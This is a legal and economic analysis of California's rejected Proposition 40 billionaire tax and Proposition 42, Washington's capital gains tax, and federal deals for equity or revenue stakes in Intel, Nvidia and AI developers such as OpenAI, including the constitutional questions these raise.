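In the California Secretary of State's *Analysis by the Legislative Analyst*, the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, a permanent loss of $1 billion a year is worth about $33 billion today, so on these estimates the tax would probably have raised at least as much as it lost. Billionaires who left before 2026 complicate the comparison, because rejecting the tax does not bring them back.

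### The vote and Proposition 42

Fifty-two percent of voters rejected Proposition 40, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Opponents outspent supporters ten to one. Their main committee raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Brin, who gave his address as Reno, Nevada, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026).

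On the same ballot, Californians narrowly approved Proposition 42, which billionaires had financed to block the tax. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that it bans new taxes on personal property, including business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. The legislature cannot override the ban, but it does not cover income. Voters that day also extended a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000.

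The union told Newsweek that it might return "to the ballot in 2028 with a billionaire tax" (Backus (2026), in *California Prop 40 results*). It would have to persuade voters to lift Proposition 42 as well, though one measure could probably do both, as Proposition 40 would have overridden the 0.4 percent limit. In June the union had offered Governor Newsom a 2 percent tax instead, and he refused.

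### The federal objections

If the measure had passed, opponents would have had 60 days to challenge it as a whole, with an appeal directly to the California Supreme Court, according to GrowSF's voter guide, *Proposition 40*. The state's amendment would not have protected the measure from challenges under the US Constitution, which limits how a state taxes people and property with ties elsewhere.

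The Supreme Court has said that the Due Process Clause requires "some definite link, some minimum connection" between a state and what it taxes. Rauh and Friedman argue that one day's residence is too weak a connection for a state to tax a worldwide fortune. They say a billionaire who moved to California on January 2 would owe nothing, while a poor man who left that day and got rich in Florida by December would owe the tax.

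Basing a tax on a single date is not unusual. Property taxes commonly depend on who owns a house on one day, and states have long taxed residents on shares wherever the certificates are. The weakness of California's tax is the gap between the date that determined residency and the later date that determined value. If an Anthropic founder had moved to Nevada in September, when Forbes valued her stake at $15.5 billion, California would still have taxed her on the $20 billion it was worth in December. Of that tax, $225 million would have been on growth after she left. According to Walczak, supporters reply that she became liable while she was a resident and that the later date only measured the amount. He asks why, by that reasoning, the state could not wait until 2040 to measure it.

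Courts also interpret the Commerce Clause to limit state taxes that burden trade between states. One way they test such a tax is to consider what would happen if every state passed the same law. In *Comptroller v. Wynne* (2015), Maryland had refused residents a full credit for income taxes they paid to other states, and the Supreme Court struck down that part of its tax system by five votes to four. Proposition 40 counted a spouse's worldwide wealth even if the spouse lived elsewhere. Walczak points out that if every state had the same law, a couple living in two states would pay 10 percent, while a couple living together would pay 5 percent. The filed text provided for any further credit that the Constitution required, which might have saved the rule.

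The same clause requires "fair apportionment", which here means that a state may tax only its reasonable share of something that several states could tax. This is separate from the rule for dividing a federal tax by population. The final version of Proposition 40 would have taxed the whole fortune of any billionaire resident in California on January 1. A taxpayer could have reduced the taxable share, normally to no less than 25 percent, by proving that she had neither substantially built nor kept her wealth in the state. An investor who had just arrived from New York would have had a strong complaint about that burden of proof, unlike a founder who had built her company in San Francisco.

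The right to travel probably adds little to the case against the tax. In *Crandall v. Nevada* (1868), the Supreme Court struck down a $1 tax on passengers leaving the state. Proposition 40 would have charged people the same amount whether they left California or stayed, and Walczak concedes that the right-to-travel argument is not clear-cut. A tax triggered by departure would be much more vulnerable, and SCOCAblog, which covers the California Supreme Court, predicts that a state exit tax on wealth would fail.

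Retroactivity was a more serious problem, because the residency date came ten months before the vote and courts distrust backdating a wholly new tax. Rauh and Friedman cite *Eastern Enterprises* for the claim that such a burden is a taking, but only four justices in that case found a taking. Turley (2025), a law professor hostile to the tax, accepts in *Welcome to Hotel California* that retroactivity alone does not make a tax unconstitutional. The drafters asked courts to substitute a later date if necessary. Walczak doubts that courts would, since California judges have repeatedly refused to rewrite tax laws.

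The full Hoover paper goes further, calling the tax a taking and a bill of attainder, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Friedman, Jaros & Rauh on California's Billionaire Tax* (2026). The attainder claim looks weak, because the measure applied to people based on their wealth and a 5 percent tax is not obviously a punishment. The abstract also contends that the measure barred Congress from allowing a federal deduction for the tax. The filed text amended California's income tax code, so the bar more likely applied only to state returns.

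In *Correcting the Record*, the drafters Brian Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske describe the critics' points as "mostly just very old arguments" that courts have kept rejecting. That is fair for objections to a state's power to tax its residents' shares, but less convincing for objections to the two dates. A founder who lived in California all year would have had a much weaker objection than one who left. A 2028 measure could avoid most of this problem by putting both dates after the election, but billionaires would then know in advance when to leave.

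### Washington's tax on sales

Washington State taxes large gains without having amended its constitution. That constitution defines property as everything "subject to ownership", requires property taxes to be uniform and caps them at 1 percent. In 1933 the state's highest court held that income is property, which ruled out a graduated income tax.

In 2021 Washington's legislature imposed a 7 percent tax on long-term capital gains above $250,000 a year, mostly from shares and bonds. Opponents called it an income tax and therefore an illegal property tax. In *Quinn v. State* (2023), the Washington Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 as an excise on selling or exchanging assets. The dissenters argued that a tax on gains is a tax on income whatever the legislature calls it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

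*Quinn* follows the reasoning used to uphold the federal stamp tax on share sales in 1904. That reasoning would not have protected Proposition 40, because a billionaire would have owed the tax without selling anything. A founder in Seattle who sold $1 billion of zero-cost stock would owe about $70 million at the rate the court upheld. In 2026 Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million. *Quinn* left the 1933 decision standing, so opponents of the new tax have a better argument than the challengers in *Quinn* had.

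### What one state can do

States can constitutionally impose some taxes that Congress may not be able to, but their taxpayers can leave. California taxes capital gains at up to 13.3 percent, or about $133 million on that $1 billion sale. If the founder first moves to Nevada, which has no income tax, she generally owes neither state tax on the sale. Texas voters barred taxes on net worth in 2023. Boll, Saez and Zucman estimate that a yearly California wealth tax would raise substantial revenue even after people moved, but Proposition 42 prevents the state from imposing one for now.

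The money would also have stayed in California. Proposition 40's full $100 billion would have come to a one-time sum of roughly $2,500 for each of the state's 39 million residents. A worker in Ohio who lost her job to software written in San Francisco would have received none of it, and Ohio has few AI fortunes of its own to tax.

Congress once reduced the incentive to move by giving estates a federal credit for state death taxes. The Supreme Court upheld the credit in 1927, and Congress phased it out by 2005. With the credit at its old top rate of 16 percent, a $100 billion estate would pay about $16 billion to the founder's state and $24 billion to the Treasury, instead of $40 billion to the Treasury. Moving would save her heirs nothing because they would pay the same total wherever she had lived, but the $16 billion would still go to the state where she died.

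## Public stakes in AI companies obtained by agreement

A company can also agree to give the public shares or part of its sales revenue, without any tax. The federal government has made several such deals since 2025, and in 2026 President Trump and OpenAI each proposed one for AI. The rules on apportionment and realization would not apply to such agreements. The legal difficulties are what officials may ask for in return and who decides how to pay the public.

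### Intel's shares and Nvidia's sales to China

In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. According to Tom's Hardware, it converted grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, into shares at $20.47 each. Intel issued about 433 million new shares for roughly $8.9 billion that the government had awarded it but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

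The CHIPS Act authorizes grants and loans but does not mention taking stock in return. In 2022 Senator Sanders tried and failed to add a requirement that the government receive stock. A challenger could cite that failure, although courts usually give little weight to proposals that Congress did not adopt. Intel wanted the money, so it had no reason to sue.

Also in August 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chips in China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. AMD accepted the same terms. In December he set the government's share at 25 percent for Nvidia's more powerful H200. Dong (2026) explains in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that this second charge works as an import duty. H200s are made in Taiwan, and those bound for China must first pass through the United States for testing. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent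 duty on imported H200s but exempted nearly every domestic use, so the duty falls almost entirely on chips bound for China.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, counts 20 private companies in which the government holds shares, warrants or "golden shares", which usually carry veto rights. Others contest the figure (Fortune, 2026).

### Trump's "pieces" and OpenAI's 5 percent

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Days later he said that the public would become "very rich" and that he would soon meet "the top 12 or 15 executives" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that his claim to be talking with the companies surprised some of them.

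OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund. Sanders's Senate bill quotes the paper's promise to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Altman met Sanders in June and told him that he supported public ownership, but not at 50 percent (Cappelletti and Kim 2026).

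In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta would also each contribute 5 percent to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. It was unclear whether any of the other companies would agree.

At the $1.2 trillion valuation that investors were discussing in September, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $60 billion, and 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth about $87.5 billion at its first closing price. Together, the stakes would equal a one-time sum of about $430 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, the rate in Sanders's bill, each person would get about $22 a year. The fund would have to sell shares to pay even that, because neither company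 is likely to pay dividends soon. Rinehart, an analyst whom Semafor quoted, expected none "in any normal sense for a very long time".

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have signed an agreement. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the 5 percent idea as very preliminary. Trump's advisers disagreed over the form. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a wealth fund. Semafor's reporter doubted that the stakes would ever materialize.

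### What consent solves

A gift is not a tax, so the Constitution's rules on apportionment, uniformity and origination in the House do not apply. There is also no need to decide whether the founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock has income. If the company issued enough new shares to give the public 5 percent, her stake would fall to about $19 billion.

A shareholder might not have agreed to give the public a stake, because the company's board decides whether to issue shares. Directors normally owe duties to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, so their boards have more room to give shares away. Google's parent and Meta are ordinary corporations, so a shareholder there would have a better argument that giving away 5 percent of the company wastes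 its assets, unless the board could show that the company received something in return.

But the more a company gets in return for its stock, the less the transfer looks like a gift. Intel received money for its stock. *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (Reuters, in The Star, 2026) lists federal funding in exchange for equity as one route to a stake, but the leading AI developers have raised most of their money privately. They mainly need contracts and permission from the government. Axios reported that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and news of the 5 percent offer came days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6.

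### Who may charge for permission

President Trump imposed tariffs on imports from most countries under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" importation during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, the Supreme Court (2026) held by six votes to three that this power does not include the power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Framers "did not vest any part of the taxing power in the Executive Branch".

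The government had conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot tax the securities trading it regulates. By the same reasoning, an official whom Congress authorized to review AI models could not charge a developer 5 percent of its stock for approving a model unless Congress had also authorized the charge.

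Of the six justices in the majority, only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the opinion requiring clear authorization from Congress for so important a power. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to decide the case. The dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, thought the 1977 law covered tariffs. They disagreed with the majority about what Congress had delegated, so their dissent offers little help to a president who has no statute.

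Dong argues that Nvidia's 15 percent payment is in that position or worse, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export license. She also cites *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), which concerned a Federal Communications Commission charge to cable operators of 30 cents a year per subscriber to help cover the agency's costs. The Supreme Court read the law on agency fees to allow charges only for the value of a service to the company paying, since a broader charge would resemble a tax. A percentage of Nvidia's sales is unrelated to the cost of reviewing its license.

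The company's agreement may not make such a charge lawful. In *Clapp v. United States* (1954), the Court of Claims ordered the government to refund money it had collected, without statutory authority, for approving the sale of ships to foreign buyers.

The 25 percent duty on H200s has a firmer legal basis in Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed import license fees under that section. Roberts left the 1976 decision in place because Section 232 mentions duties and gives the president broad discretion, but he declined to extend it. Dong, an advocate writing before the tariff ruling, objects that this duty does not adjust imports, since Trump justified it by the country's dependence on foreign chips and then exempted nearly all the chips used in the United States. That seems to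 describe accurately how the duty works, and it strengthens the argument that the duty is really a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

### Conditions that the government may attach

The Constitution limits what officials can ask for in exchange for a benefit, even when a statute authorizes the request. The most useful precedent for the government is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A company that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its safety data, which the agency could use when reviewing competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that this was not a taking if the company knew the terms when it submitted the data, because it received a valuable registration in return.

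In *Horne*, the raisin case, the government made this argument and lost. Roberts replied that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A powerful AI model is probably closer to a pesticide, at least if the government reviews its release because it might be dangerous. But Monsanto's data helped the agency judge whether pesticides were safe, while owning 5 percent of OpenAI's shares would give a reviewer no information about a model. A court could therefore reject a demand for stock even if it would accept a demand for test results.

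Conditions on federal money are easier to defend. Congress may attach them to grants if it states them clearly, and Intel could have refused the grants. The Intel deal is vulnerable because the administration, rather than Congress, added the condition three years after Congress passed the law authorizing the grants.

### Who could object

Under the deal, Nvidia can keep 75 percent of its H200 revenue from China. If it sued and won, it might lose its licenses and keep nothing, so Dong looks for other plaintiffs. Cloud companies that rent computing to Chinese customers could lose business to the newly licensed chips, and American buyers could wait longer for their own chips. California might sue because the payments reduce the profit it taxes. If Nvidia paid $250 million and made a tenth of its sales in California, the state's 8.84 percent tax would yield about $2.2 million less.

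Fewer people could challenge a voluntary stake in an AI developer. A shareholder who objected might lose, as Starr did in the AIG case, because any claim would belong to the company. The best plaintiff would be a developer that refused to give up shares and then could not get its model approved, but it would have to prove that its refusal was the reason it did not get approval.

### Paying the public

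Whether the government obtains AI wealth by tax or by gift, it needs authorization from Congress to distribute it. Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only under appropriations "made by law", and Congress has the power to dispose of federal property, which would include shares. Trump could therefore not hand out government-owned "pieces" of companies unless a statute allowed it.

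The companies could avoid this by giving shares directly to citizens or to a private trust. Trump Accounts could not easily hold the shares, because the 2025 law generally limits them to broad index funds until the child turns 18. To use these accounts, Congress would have to change the law, or someone would have to sell the AI shares and deposit the cash.

Congress has ample power to pay everyone. In *Helvering v. Davis* (1937), a shareholder in a Boston electric company challenged the taxes Congress had imposed to finance old-age pensions under the Social Security Act. The Supreme Court upheld the program 7–2. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that Congress decides what serves the general welfare unless its choice is clearly arbitrary. He added that a state that offered generous pensions on its own would attract poor people from elsewhere and put its employers at a disadvantage, so the problem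 called for national action. In 2020 Congress sent most adults up to $1,200 each as a tax credit, which the Treasury paid even to people who owed no tax.

Equal payments are the safest legally, but the Constitution does not require them. Alaska's first dividend plan set payments at $50 for each year a resident had lived there since statehood in 1959. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) because the state had no good reason to reward past residence. Anthropic has suggested capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Congress could easily defend that priority because it is based on present need.

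Alaska's experience also shows that a fund doesn't guarantee a steady dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the next year the state's highest court upheld the veto, holding that the dividend depends on yearly appropriations like other spending. A federal dividend would be no more secure. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, even if they have paid taxes toward them.

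People who dislike the spending can rarely sue over it. In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court rejected a taxpayer's challenge to federal grants for maternal and infant health because her share of the Treasury's money was tiny and she suffered no injury of her own. The main exception, from 1968, covers spending that supports religion. A company that pays a special tax is in a better position to sue. In *United States v. Butler* (1936), the Court let a cotton mill's receivers challenge payments to farmers because the tax they owed existed to fund those payments. An AI developer could try the same argument against an earmarked token tax, but no one could use it against a voluntary fund, because no one would be forced to pay into it.

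### Two objections to negotiated stakes

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose article inspired Sanders's bill, object to firm-by-firm deals mainly because they lack a public process. They call such deals "another form of corruption", in which AI companies pay to delay regulation and the public never learns what the president gave up. They expect the deals to produce nonvoting shares or a claim on revenue, which this administration or the next could cancel. They add that a statute would be safer for companies too, because officials who bargain case by case can later act against them. The administration had recently forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline.

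The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses whether Altman wants to befriend Trump, win over the public or secure government contracts. Suspicion about the exchange is reasonable, but Congress could address much of it by approving a negotiated stake, publishing its terms and requiring a vote before any sale.

Analysts at the Cato Institute and R Street, two free-market groups, object to public ownership itself because the government would profit from the success of companies it regulates. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned against nationalization and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). If the public held $60 billion of OpenAI stock and a safety review cut the company's value by a tenth, the fund would lose $6 billion. Giving up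 voting rights, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz would regret, would not remove this conflict of interest.

The government already has a similar interest in every profitable company, since it collects 21 percent of their taxable profit while regulating them. But the corporate tax also applies to OpenAI's competitors, so the Treasury can gain when a new company takes OpenAI's customers. A fund that owned 5 percent of four developers, including OpenAI, would lose if that company was not one of the four.
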